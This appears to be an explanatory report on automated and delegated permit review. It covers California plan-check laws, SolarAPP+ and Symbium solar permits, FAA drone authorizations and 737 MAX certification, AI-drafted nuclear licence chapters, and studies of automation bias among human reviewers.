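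These audits are far more demanding than Florida's. If a certifier submits five faulty plans in weeks when the city audits exactly a fifth of submissions, the chance that auditors pick none of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the certifier has roughly a two in three chance of facing at least one audit. The chance is higher in quiet weeks, since a city with three submissions has to audit at least one. A city can also adopt an ordinance that lets it fine or exclude anyone who certifies noncompliant plans twice or more.

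The audits come late, though. The city has five business days after issuing the permit to start an audit and another 10 to send a correction notice. By then the builder may have spent three weeks on the kitchen and covered up the work that needs changing.

The restaurant law excludes improvements that are subject to plan review under the state's retail food code, but that code requires plan review for anyone who remodels a food facility. Read literally, the exclusion could remove most of the restaurants the law was supposed to help. San Diego accepts restaurant applications anyway and asks the certifier whether the county health department needs to review them. The City of San Diego's *AB 671* also commits city staff to review the certified plans within the 20 days, so the certifier's signature there speeds up the city's review but doesn't replace it.

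Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2418 on September 30, 2026, extending private plan checking to small business premises. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *AB 2418* (2026), requires a city that is running late to first try to hire a private checker itself. Applicants may choose their own only if the city finds nobody available or qualified, and they must choose from the city's list if there is one. The law expires at the start of 2032.

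Legislators seem to have become more cautious as the bill advanced. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2418* (2026) describes a June version that would have lasted until 2037, and its summary lists no audits. The committee's staff accepted that private checkers should bear more of the liability, but argued that the city still approves the permit and should ultimately be responsible for the building's safety.

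On the same day, the governor signed AB 1693, which extends the restaurant model to shops. CALBO, California's association of building officials, had opposed the bill in *AB 1693 (Zbur)* (2026) because designers could in effect approve their own work. The final law still lets designers certify their own plans and keeps the weekly 20% audit, but it drops the restaurant law's deemed approval, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1693* (2026). If the city doesn't review a shop owner's application within 20 business days, the owner therefore has grounds for a complaint but no permit, whereas the Florida homeowner gets a permit the next business day.

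## Permits that software issues without a human reviewer

A licensed person has to swear that the plans for a Florida water heater comply, even when software checks them. Permits for rooftop solar panels can be more automatic. A contractor enters a system's details into the program SolarAPP+, which checks them against building, electrical and fire codes. If the design passes, the contractor can get a permit immediately, without anyone in the building department having to look at it first. SolarAPP+'s *Streamlined Solar Permitting* lists the tool as available in more than 340 localities.

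The US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed SolarAPP+ with local governments, building-code writers and the solar industry, and launched it in July 2021. In December 2024 NREL handed the software to a nonprofit, the SolarAPP Foundation. The foundation's board, as listed on the SolarAPP+ website, includes people from the International Code Council and two city governments, but also from Tesla and Sunrun, which install solar systems.

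### From a form to a permit

Suppose the workshop's owner wants solar panels on their house. The contractor fills in a form instead of submitting the usual site plan and wiring diagram. The form covers the solar panels, the wires and breakers, the house's electrical panel, and the inverter, which turns the solar panels' direct current into the alternating current that houses use. According to SolarAPP+'s *Technical FAQ*, the software looks up much of the equipment in the California Energy Commission's databases. It then calculates what the code requires, such as the wire size, and compares the results with the contractor's choices. Each locality can enter its own wind speeds, snow loads and temperatures.

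One calculation checks whether the solar panels could overload the busbar, a metal bar in the electrical panel that feeds the house's circuits. The main breaker limits the current from the grid, but the solar panels add more, so the combined current can overload the bar without tripping the breaker. A sample approval document from NREL gives the electrical code's usual rule for a bar with the two sources at opposite ends. The main breaker's rating plus 125% of the solar output current must not exceed 120% of the bar's rating.

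For a 200-amp busbar with a 200-amp main breaker, the limit is 240 amps, which leaves 40 amps for the solar side. The inverter can therefore supply up to 40 ÷ 1.25 = 32 amps. A 34-amp inverter fails because 1.25 × 34 + 200 is 242.5 amps.

If every test passes, the software produces an approval document and an inspection checklist with the values for this house. After installation, an inspector compares the equipment on site with the checklist. According to SolarAPP+'s *How do inspections work if no plan set is submitted?*, the inspector should issue a corrections notice if anything differs.

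The software accepts much of what the contractor enters without verifying it. The contractor attests that the panels won't go on an unpermitted structure and that their fire rating matches the roof's. A contractor who wants a smaller main breaker enters the house's electrical load, and the software checks the breaker against that figure without calculating the load itself. It also uses the contractor's figure for the roof's area to calculate how much clear space firefighters need around the panels. No one from the city checks whether that space is there, or whether the roof "appears to be structurally sound", until the inspection.

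### Who gave the software this power

By adopting SolarAPP+, a locality in effect decides in advance to approve every design that passes. In most places, the contractor uploads the tool's approved documents to the locality's own permitting system, which then issues the permit instantly. Where the building department takes applications only in person or by post or email, SolarAPP+ collects the fee and issues the permit itself. Either way, the permit comes from the local authority, according to the International Code Council's *Contribute to the SolarAPP and help streamline residential solar permitting processes*.

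California's *Senate Bill No. 379* (SB 379, 2022) required cities and counties with more than 50,000 people to have an automated platform for home solar permits by September 30, 2023. Smaller cities had another year. The law exempts cities with fewer than 5,000 people, as well as counties with fewer than 150,000 and all the cities in them. The platform must handle solar systems of up to 38.4 kilowatts, with or without batteries, but a city needn't automate permits for designs that SolarAPP+ can't process.

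The legislature cited the cost of permitting and the state's clean energy goals as its reasons for the bill. It made no finding on whether software reviews designs as well as people do. SolarAPP+ had been public for only about 14 months when the governor signed the bill.

California had already taken most of the judgement out of these solar permits, though. Earlier law required cities to approve solar systems through a building permit "or similar nondiscretionary permit", so an official couldn't refuse a compliant system because it was ugly. Automating that decision would also comply with Germany's rule against automating discretionary decisions. SB 379 treats permits issued by the platform as ordinary city permits, and the codified text on FindLaw applies a city's usual liabilities and immunities to them.

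### What SolarAPP+ refuses to handle

SolarAPP+ doesn't accept systems on the ground, on apartment or commercial buildings, or on roofs where weights hold the panels down. The City of La Quinta's *SolarAPP+ Eligibility Criteria* also rule out carports, patio covers, houses of more than three storeys and any job that alters the building's structure. The electrical limits include a 400-amp main service and a 225-amp busbar, according to SolarAPP+.

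Many of the exclusions remove cases that would need an engineer's judgement. For example, NREL's *SolarAPP PV+ST Eligibility* (2022) capped the weight of the panels and their hardware at 4 pounds per square foot. It also excluded batteries in living spaces, as well as metal and low-slope roofs where the snow load was more than 15 pounds per square foot.

A contractor whose project is outside these limits applies through the locality's ordinary process, so a mistaken refusal only delays the owner. A mistaken approval could put a fire hazard on the roof, so it makes sense to draw the limits cautiously. Applicants in Honolulu may not have this fallback if CivCheck wrongly fails a house.

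The limits have loosened. In 2025 the foundation let localities opt into permits for newly built houses and added support for projects that involve trenching, according to SolarAPP+'s *Software Releases*.

### When a fixed rule is wrong

A rapid shutdown device lowers the voltage on a roof in an emergency so that firefighters can work there more safely. SolarAPP+ should reject a device that can't withstand the solar panel's highest voltage, which occurs in cold weather. Suppose a panel produces 50 volts at 25°C and gains 0.27% for each degree it cools. At −10°C it produces 50 × (1 + 0.0027 × 35), or about 54.7 volts. A device with a 52-volt limit is adequate at 25°C but isn't safe on a roof that gets that cold.

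SolarAPP+'s check for this "wasn't running correctly" until the foundation fixed it on October 20, 2026. The release notes don't give the number of designs that wrongly passed. According to the previous month's notes, the software had also left a temperature correction out of some wire-size calculations. Other bugs had the opposite effect, such as one that rejected certain compliant panels with built-in inverters.

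A human reviewer could easily miss an underrated device too, but probably wouldn't miss it in every application. The inspection may not catch the error either, because the checklist comes from the same software, so an inspector who finds the approved device on the roof will see a match. Unlike a department with paper files, the foundation should be able to search its records for every design with an affected device.

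### Symbium's instant permits

Cities can comply with SB 379 by using other software, and several have chosen Symbium. Symbium grew out of a project at Stanford University's AI lab to translate laws into computer code, according to Lorinc's *AI is shaking up local permitting processes*. *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (2025) calls this approach computational law and compares it to TurboTax, which applies tax rules to a person's figures and fills in the forms.

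Bakersfield launched its full instant-permit service in July 2025 for rooftop solar, electrical panel upgrades, home car chargers and new roofs. Staff used to spend 30 minutes to an hour on each review, and applicants waited a day or two. The city manager, Christian Clegg, said in KERO's *No lines, no paperwork Bakersfield permits go digital* that an "instant" permit takes 10 to 15 minutes in total.

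Culver City started with a narrower service in February 2026, for solar panels and batteries only. In *Expedited Solar Permits*, the city promises a permit "without manual review", and the software also verifies the contractor's licence. Applicants who don't qualify can email an application and go through plan review.

Other cities have gone further than the state requires. Pinole also offers instant permits for water pipes and for replacing gas heating and water heaters with electric ones, though the software may send some projects to staff, according to the city's *Instant Permitting for Residential Energy Projects*. Santa Clarita's *Instant Online Permits* explains that applicants get approved documents from Symbium and then obtain the permit separately from the building department.

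News reports describe Symbium as AI, and it is AI in the older sense of a program that reasons from rules people wrote. It doesn't appear to use a generative model to decide whether a project complies. Symbium's chief executive, Leila Banijamali, told KERO that the company tests the software with the city to make sure it doesn't "hallucinate" and gives the same response every time. SolarAPP+'s electrical tests are also fixed calculations. The SolarAPP+ release notes mention an "AI Review Dashboard" that shows items for licence verification, so AI may help with contractors' paperwork.

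Banijamali also said that Symbium is always 100% accurate, which is much harder to believe. Bakersfield had processed just over 500 permits by then. Even if someone had carefully checked 500 typical permits and found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

### What the inspection results show

SolarAPP+ has much better published evidence, though most of it comes from the laboratory that developed the tool. NREL, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), has compared SolarAPP+ projects with traditional ones for each year since 2021. In 2024, 861 installers submitted 37,393 permits through the software, according to NLR's newest report, *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026). By the end of that year, 264 localities were using or piloting it. A typical SolarAPP+ project got through permitting and inspection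 12 business days sooner than a traditional one. NLR estimates that local staff saved about 18,400 hours, or roughly half an hour per permit.

The software may not account for all of the faster progress. *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024) found a gap of 14.5 business days between SolarAPP+ and traditional projects, yet the median traditional review took only seven. Revisions, which the seven days exclude, could explain part of the difference. But installers who use SolarAPP+ may also be quicker at finishing jobs and booking inspections.

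The share of projects that fail an inspection is the closest measure of safety in these reports. Cook and colleagues had suitable records from 11 localities for solar projects without batteries. Among these, about 35% of SolarAPP+ projects failed at least one inspection, compared with 29% of traditionally permitted projects.

Phoenix accounts for much of that gap. It had the most SolarAPP+ permits and was one of the few places where SolarAPP+ projects failed more often than traditional ones. Without Phoenix, the failure rates were 23% for SolarAPP+ projects and 26% for traditional ones. The software applies largely the same rules everywhere, so the Phoenix result may have more to do with local contractors or inspectors.

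Earlier results were more favourable. In NREL's 2021 data from seven localities, SolarAPP+ projects failed 17% of inspections and traditional projects failed 27%, but NREL described the failure rates as not significantly different. NREL's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2022 Data)* reported that SolarAPP+ projects failed about 28% less often than traditional ones. The 2021 percentages count failed inspections and the 2023 percentages count projects that failed at least once, so they aren't directly comparable.

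Differences in project type could produce a gap like the one in 2021 even if the software made no difference. SolarAPP+ accepts only fairly simple systems, and those it refuses go through traditional review. Suppose simple projects fail 17% of inspections and complicated ones fail 37%, whoever reviews the design. If half of the traditional projects are complicated, that group will fail 27% of inspections, while SolarAPP+ projects will fail 17%. Contractors also choose which route to use, and the more careful ones may prefer SolarAPP+. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't control for such differences, and they treat any improvement in inspection results as a hypothesis.

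A failed inspection is also a poor measure of danger. Among the SolarAPP+ failures with a known cause, some of which had more than one, 78% involved poor installation work. About 17% involved a missing checklist or a system that didn't match the approved design, and 13% were mostly cases where the contractor or homeowner wasn't there to meet the inspector. Most of the failures are therefore weak evidence of how well the software reviewed the design, and a badly designed system can pass if the contractor installs it exactly as approved.

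SolarAPP+ permits have also shifted toward systems with batteries since then, from 26% in 2023 to 73% in 2024. Cook and colleagues had only 156 inspection records for SolarAPP+ projects with batteries. SolarAPP+ did at least as well as traditional permitting in all six localities with enough of these records to compare, but this is limited evidence about the systems that now make up most SolarAPP+ permits.

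This evidence suggests only that automatic permits haven't caused an obvious rise in failed inspections. A blind review like Seattle's test of CivCheck would show more directly whether the software approves unsafe designs.

### Why solar permits suit automation

The workshop would be a poor candidate for an automatic permit. House roofs pose much the same problem each time, and SolarAPP+ turns away most of the unusual ones. This narrow scope makes it feasible to write a complete set of rules and leave whatever the software can't test to the inspector. Seattle found it much harder to do this for whole houses. Completeness also matters more without a human reviewer, because nobody else will check the design for violations that the rules don't cover.

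The contractor also selects the inverter from a list on the form, so the software can't misread its rating on a drawing. But the contractor can still enter false information. If they report a 225-amp busbar in a house with a 200-amp one, the software will allow an inverter of up to 56 amps instead of 32. An inspector can catch this by reading the label on the electrical panel, so a city can accept information it hasn't verified.

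Repeatable results let an official approve designs in advance. Once a city has tested the busbar rule on enough examples, it knows how the software will treat the next house. The city would be much less able to predict a generative model's decisions, since even a small change in wording might change the answer. A model could more safely help the contractor fill in the form, because the application would still have to pass the fixed rules and the inspection.

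When software issues a permit for a solar system, somebody still inspects the work while it is fairly easy to correct. Most of the system stays visible, and an electrician can replace the wrong breaker. By contrast, a workshop footing that is too small may be under concrete and soil within days. Drone pilots can get automatic authorization for some flights without any such inspection, so these authorizations depend more heavily on the limits set beforehand.

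The solar inspection may also become partly automated. In October 2025, staff at the California Energy Commission proposed a grant of about $4 million to the SolarAPP Foundation, mostly to develop AI-assisted remote inspections from photos and video. The commission's *Backup Materials for SolarAPP Foundation* (2025) argue that this would spare inspectors from climbing onto roofs and would be more thorough than looking up from the ground. Both benefits are plausible, but if a model decides whether the photos match the checklist and an inspector simply accepts its answer, a project could go from application to final approval without anyone from the city examining it.

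Bakersfield and Symbium are trying to automate permits for backyard cottages, which currently take three or four months. They plan to use the city's generic plans, so people can settle most of the design questions before an owner applies. The software would then mainly have to check whether a known cottage fits a particular lot, which is much easier than reviewing a new design. The city would still need reliable information about the site, since a cottage that is safe on firm, level ground may need different foundations on a slope.

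## Waivers and safety certification in aviation and nuclear power

SolarAPP+ can approve a solar system because the electrical code sets limits that a program can compare with the design. An applicant who needs a waiver has usually failed such a comparison or expects to. Somebody then has to judge whether the design serves the rule's purpose another way, or whether the reason for departing from the rule is good enough.

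### Judging a rule's purpose

A program checking the building code can only confirm that the code doesn't mention the composite panels the workshop's owner wants for the floor. To approve the panels as an alternative, the building official must find that they comply with the code's intent and are at least equivalent to what it prescribes in strength, durability, fire safety and several other respects. The panels might easily carry 125 pounds per square foot at room temperature but soften quickly in a fire. The official has to decide which tests are sufficient and whether the panels passed them.

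The code also lets the official modify a requirement that is impractical in a particular building. For example, the owner of an old warehouse might be unable to widen a stair without removing a wall that holds up the roof. The official may accept the narrower stair only after finding that it fits the code's purpose and doesn't make the building less safe.

Under 14 CFR 21.21, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives a manufacturer a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, if it finds that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The FAA can also approve a design that fails to meet one of these rules if other factors provide "an equivalent level of safety".

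One of those rules requires engine instruments to mark each safe operating limit with a red line. Suppose a new cockpit display shows engine temperature only as a number, with no dial to mark. A fixed-rule checker would fail the display. The manufacturer could propose a number that turns red at the limit, but someone would have to judge whether a busy pilot would notice it as quickly as a red line on a dial.

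Under 10 CFR 50.12, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may exempt a reactor from a rule if the exemption is lawful, poses no undue risk to public health and safety, and is consistent with national security. The NRC also requires special circumstances, such as a case where applying the rule isn't necessary to achieve its purpose.

The NRC's rule on emergency cooling exists to stop fuel from overheating when a reactor loses its coolant. The rule named two kinds of alloy for the tubes that hold the fuel, so operators had to request exemptions to use a newer alloy. NRC staff granted exemptions after concluding from test data that the rule's limits would protect the newer tubes too.

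Undue hardship can also count as a special circumstance if complying would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule. An exemption could therefore leave a reactor somewhat less safe than the rule would have, as long as the extra risk isn't undue. Engineers can estimate that risk, but deciding how much of it the public should bear is partly a political judgement.

The engine anti-ice system on Boeing's 737 MAX 7, a small airliner, could overheat and damage the engine's inlet if pilots left it on in dry air for more than about five minutes. Boeing asked the FAA for a temporary exemption while it designed a fix, and proposed to rely on pilots to switch the system off in time. A program could time the five minutes, but somebody had to judge whether passengers' safety should depend on a pilot remembering. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of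 another 737 MAX in flight and senators opposed it.

A current language model may be very good at parts of this work, such as finding similar past waivers, explaining why a rule exists and pointing out a hazard that the applicant overlooked. But an unusual waiver has no known answer to check the model's analysis against, whereas a city can test SolarAPP+'s busbar rule on cases with known answers. Granting a waiver also exposes people to a risk they didn't choose, which is a reason to make an official accountable for the decision even if the model's analysis is excellent.

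### Drone flights that software can authorize

Suppose an engineering firm wants to use a small drone to photograph the roof of a workshop near an airport. Part 107, the FAA's rules for commercial drones under 55 pounds, requires permission from air traffic control to fly there. The firm can request it through an app connected to the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), which covers 726 airports according to the FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)*.

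FAA facilities have mapped the altitudes up to which small drones may fly with automatic permission. If the limit over the workshop is 200 feet and the firm asks for 150, LAANC checks the request against the map and any airspace restrictions, then approves it within seconds. FAA's *Supporting Statement A* calls this processing "fully automated".

If the firm asks for 300 feet, the air traffic manager responsible for that airspace must decide. FAA's *Part 107 Airspace Authorizations* requires at least 72 hours' notice for these requests. According to FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs*, a request that the manager doesn't answer expires three hours before the planned flight. The drone then can't make that flight, whereas in Florida the water heater is in effect approved if an official misses the deadline.

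Staff make the important judgement before anyone files a request, when they decide how high drones can safely fly in each area. LAANC then applies that decision to each flight. The request gives the pilot's contact details and the flight's time, place and altitude, so LAANC cannot assess the pilot's skill. The air traffic facility can rescind any authorization, including an automatic one, but the cancellation takes effect only after the operator acknowledges the message. If time is short, staff may have to phone the operator.

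Part 107 operators made about 561,000 requests through LAANC in the 2025 fiscal year, 19% more than the year before. Some of these still needed a manager's decision. FAA (2025) expects about 925,000 LAANC requests a year, including those for recreational flights. Spending ten minutes on each would take staff about 154,000 hours a year, which is a strong practical reason to automate the routine ones.

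### Drone waivers that still go to a person

Now suppose the firm wants to inspect 10 miles of power line with a drone that will fly out of the pilot's sight. Part 107 doesn't allow that without an operational waiver, which the FAA may grant if it finds that the flight would be safe under the waiver's terms. The FAA can't decide this from an altitude map, because it needs to know how the firm will detect other aircraft, what the drone will do if it loses its radio link, and who might be underneath. The applicant has the burden of proof, according to the FAA text reproduced in Purdue University's *(NEW) FAA Operational Waiver Process*.

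The firm must apply through the FAA's newer website, Aviation Safety Hub, although FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* still directs applicants to the older one, DroneZone. FAA's *Request and Manage a Part 107 Operational Waiver* explains the current procedure. The firm describes the flight, and the system suggests which rules need waiving. If the firm uploads a description of its operation, automated tools read the first 150 pages and draft answers to the FAA's safety questions. The firm should check and edit these answers before submitting them. "Someone from the FAA" then reviews them and may ask for more information before the agency grants or denies the waiver. The FAA aims to decide within 90 days.

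The drafting tools save typing, but they can also produce answers that look complete when information is missing. If the firm explains on page 160 what happens when the radio link fails, the draft answers will omit that explanation unless an employee adds it. The FAA also warns that it reviews only the excerpts of an operations manual that address its safety questions.

A waiver removes only some limits. A drone waiver that the FAA granted in 2026 exempts its holder from rules on keeping the drone in sight and on flying over people and moving vehicles, but in controlled airspace the holder still has to stay within the altitudes on the facility maps.

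AI may also help the FAA's reviewers. In the executive order *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump told the agency to start deploying AI tools by early October 2025 to "assist in and expedite" waiver reviews. The tools are supposed to find similar past cases and recommend consistent safety measures.

The FAA's interim notice, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), prohibited staff from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision and required a person to check all AI output. The notice was due to expire in March 2026. The FAA's parent department, the DOT, has since issued a broader policy, *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). Under that policy, if staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. A certificate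 of waiver would presumably count as such a document.

An employee who validates a result can still be influenced by it. Charlton Evans warns in *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI Reviewing It*, published in the trade publication Autonomy Global, that a model trained on past decisions will favour applications that resemble earlier approvals. Evans offers no measurements, but the concern is reasonable because the executive order specifically calls for tools that look for precedents, and the first firm to propose a new way of detecting aircraft won't have one.

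Evans also argues that applicants should be able to learn how AI contributed to a denial. That may be difficult because the department's policy is to delete generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff have moved them into official records. If a reviewer questions a model in the first week of a 90-day review, the exchange could be deleted long before the applicant receives the denial.

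The executive order offers a better way to use precedents, in which AI tools should help the FAA find kinds of flight it approves repeatedly so that it can replace individual waivers with a general rule. The agency has proposed such a rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The order called for a final version within 240 days, by February 1, 2026, but *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3 that the rule was still under federal review. Under a good general rule, the power line inspection could become much more like a code check, but people at the FAA would first have to decide which safety measures are enough.

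### Who makes the findings for an airliner

An airliner is too complicated for the FAA to check every part itself. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on which rules apply, including special conditions for features the existing rules didn't anticipate. The manufacturer then produces drawings, calculations and test results to show that the design complies. For each requirement, someone acting for the FAA must find that this evidence is good enough. The FAA issues the type certificate once these findings are complete. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

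The person who makes a finding often doesn't work for the FAA. Federal law lets the agency delegate this work to qualified private individuals and companies. A large manufacturer can hold an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit of its own employees act on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, for example, one engineer might test a wing, and another engineer in the unit might find that the test shows compliance.

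Members of Boeing's unit assess their own employer's aircraft, whereas a Florida private provider can't review a building that their own firm designed. There is a serious reason for Boeing's arrangement, which is that the people who understand a new wing best usually work for the company that designed it. The arrangement depends on unit members being free to report problems and on the FAA knowing enough to choose which findings to make itself rather than delegate.

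### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An early version could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to slower flight and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff didn't learn the full extent of these changes.

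The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Bad sensor data then set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019. It concluded that the amount of delegation needn't compromise safety if the FAA stays sufficiently involved, but that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The FAA could still legally have refused the certificate, but it lacked information that might have led it to do so.

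Boeing had some of that information. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

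Pressure from the employer may have discouraged reporting. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded perceived undue pressure. This suggests the unit was much less independent than its legal role required, though it doesn't establish that pressure caused the silence about MCAS. Keeping decisions inside the government wouldn't have solved everything, since the committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing over the agency's own specialists about protecting the MAX's rudder cables.

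Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an airliner's flight path without direct input from the pilot. The FAA must approve the members of a company's unit, and the law prohibits the company from interfering with their work. For features whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the FAA generally can't delegate findings until it has checked the assumptions about human behavior, such as a four-second reaction time.

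The law also created an expert panel, which reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit in ways that made retaliation harder. The panel found that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. FAA inspectors and Boeing's unit were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

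An AI tool in such a unit would have no salary to lose, but the manufacturer might still choose the tool, write its instructions and decide which results to send to the FAA. The tool might help if the FAA ran it. Software can easily compare every version of a safety document and flag a change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, which is tedious work for a person. The FAA would need both versions, though, and a law that forces the manufacturer to disclose them is probably more useful than a better model.

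European guidance on AI in aviation mostly concerns AI on board aircraft or in air traffic control, and has little to do with who approves a design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper sorts these systems partly by how much authority their human users keep. The manufacturer must supply evidence that the AI is trustworthy, and the agency still decides whether to certify the product. The FAA's roadmap on AI safety similarly treats AI as a tool and calls for a clear assignment of responsibility.

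### AI on both sides of a nuclear licence

A company that wants to build a reactor must submit a long safety analysis to the NRC. The agency's staff study it, ask formal questions and write their own evaluation. AI now helps write and review these applications.

In a demonstration announced in spring 2026, the US Department of Energy and its partners used a tool from Everstar to write one chapter of a licence application. The tool worked from a preliminary safety analysis for a high-temperature gas reactor, the kind of document the department uses when it authorizes reactors itself. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the tool produced 208 pages in about a day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. According to ExecutiveGov, it also identified missing information that a full application would need.

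An expert who reviewed the chapter compared it to a "Revision 0 document", a first version that others will correct. Checking it would take much longer than generating it. At ten minutes a page, one careful reader would need about 35 hours for the 208 pages, not counting time to fix mistakes.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate. Experts there judged an AI-written safety chapter to be an acceptable technical first draft and expected such tools to halve the effort of preparing a document. The draft still needed better technical precision and clearer links to its sources. A reviewer who can't trace a coolant temperature to a test or calculation has to find the evidence again or take the number on trust. The government cloud service limited which models the team could use, so a newer model might do better.

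Graham reported in June 2026 that Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, had said AI was shortening the agency's licensing reviews. Reviews are months shorter, according to the article's headline, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. The agency has also been reforming its licensing under a 2025 executive order, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction is due to AI.

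*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) claims that an AI-assisted process could cut nuclear review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. The slides also suggest that applying the process to all federal paperwork could save almost 1% of US economic output. That is a huge extrapolation, since reviewing a tax form is very different work from reviewing a reactor's safety analysis.

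In the NRC's public statements, its staff still make the decisions. The agency's vision for AI is about "empowering staff to efficiently make risk-informed decisions", and its inventory of AI uses describes tools that assist staff with their regulatory responsibilities. These statements of purpose are less specific than the Transportation Department's requirement that a qualified employee validate the results. The Atomic Energy Act protects human decision-making more firmly, because it makes the Commission responsible for finding that a reactor will adequately protect the public. An AI tool can draft the evaluation behind that finding, but the Commission can't let the tool make the finding without a change in the law.

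Under a final rule from October 2026, the NRC can draw directly on earlier Energy Department or War Department authorizations of demonstration reactors when it reviews commercial versions of the same designs, so developers may soon be able to reuse more of their evidence. The rule is not about AI, and it could spare the agency from repeating good work. But if the original safety analysis understated how hot the fuel gets in an accident, an AI tool could copy the figure accurately into the commercial application, and an NRC reviewer could then find that it matches the earlier authorization. The figures would match because they share a source, so the reviewer would have to go back to the fuel tests to discover the error.

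## How well human reviewers catch the errors of automated tools

A rule that a person must approve a design protects the public only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the 1990s, first with flight simulators and later with doctors. They call relying too much on software automation bias, and they divide it into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software didn't report it, as when a plan reviewer overlooks an illegal escape window that the software passed. In a commission error, a person follows the software's advice even though better information contradicts it, as when a reviewer tells the designer to enlarge a legal window because the software flagged it.

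### Experiments with unreliable advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the best-known experiments and published it in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the result as a warning about modern cockpit design.

In a simple flight simulator, 80 students had to track a target, watch a set of gauges and respond when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a computerized aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

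In *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. An engineering office that counted only its total errors would see a similar improvement, and might not notice that its staff used to catch some of the remaining errors.

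*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that working radiologists were much less accurate when they were given wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and for 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

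These figures compare good suggestions with bad ones, so part of the gap reflects how much the good ones helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated. But the experiment shows that years of experience reduced the effect without removing it.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

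In a newer mammography study, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The study compared each reader's work without AI to their work with a commercial AI tool six weeks later.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers the results, which appeared in July 2026. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less intently, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers were right more often than they had been without it. The sample of ten readers is small, but the lower detection rate is worrying for plan review because a reviewer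 gets no prompt to look for a violation that the software has missed.

Software that withholds low-confidence answers may not solve this problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested such an AI with hospital clinicians diagnosing the causes of acute respiratory failure. It reports less harm from automation bias overall but more false negatives, meaning conditions that the clinicians failed to diagnose. A plan reviewer could similarly take "not checked" to mean "probably fine".

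Having radiologists reach their own view before they saw the AI's result brought little benefit in a 2026 experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When radiologists saw a wrong AI result first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it only after an initial reading, they still switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both rates by about half. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

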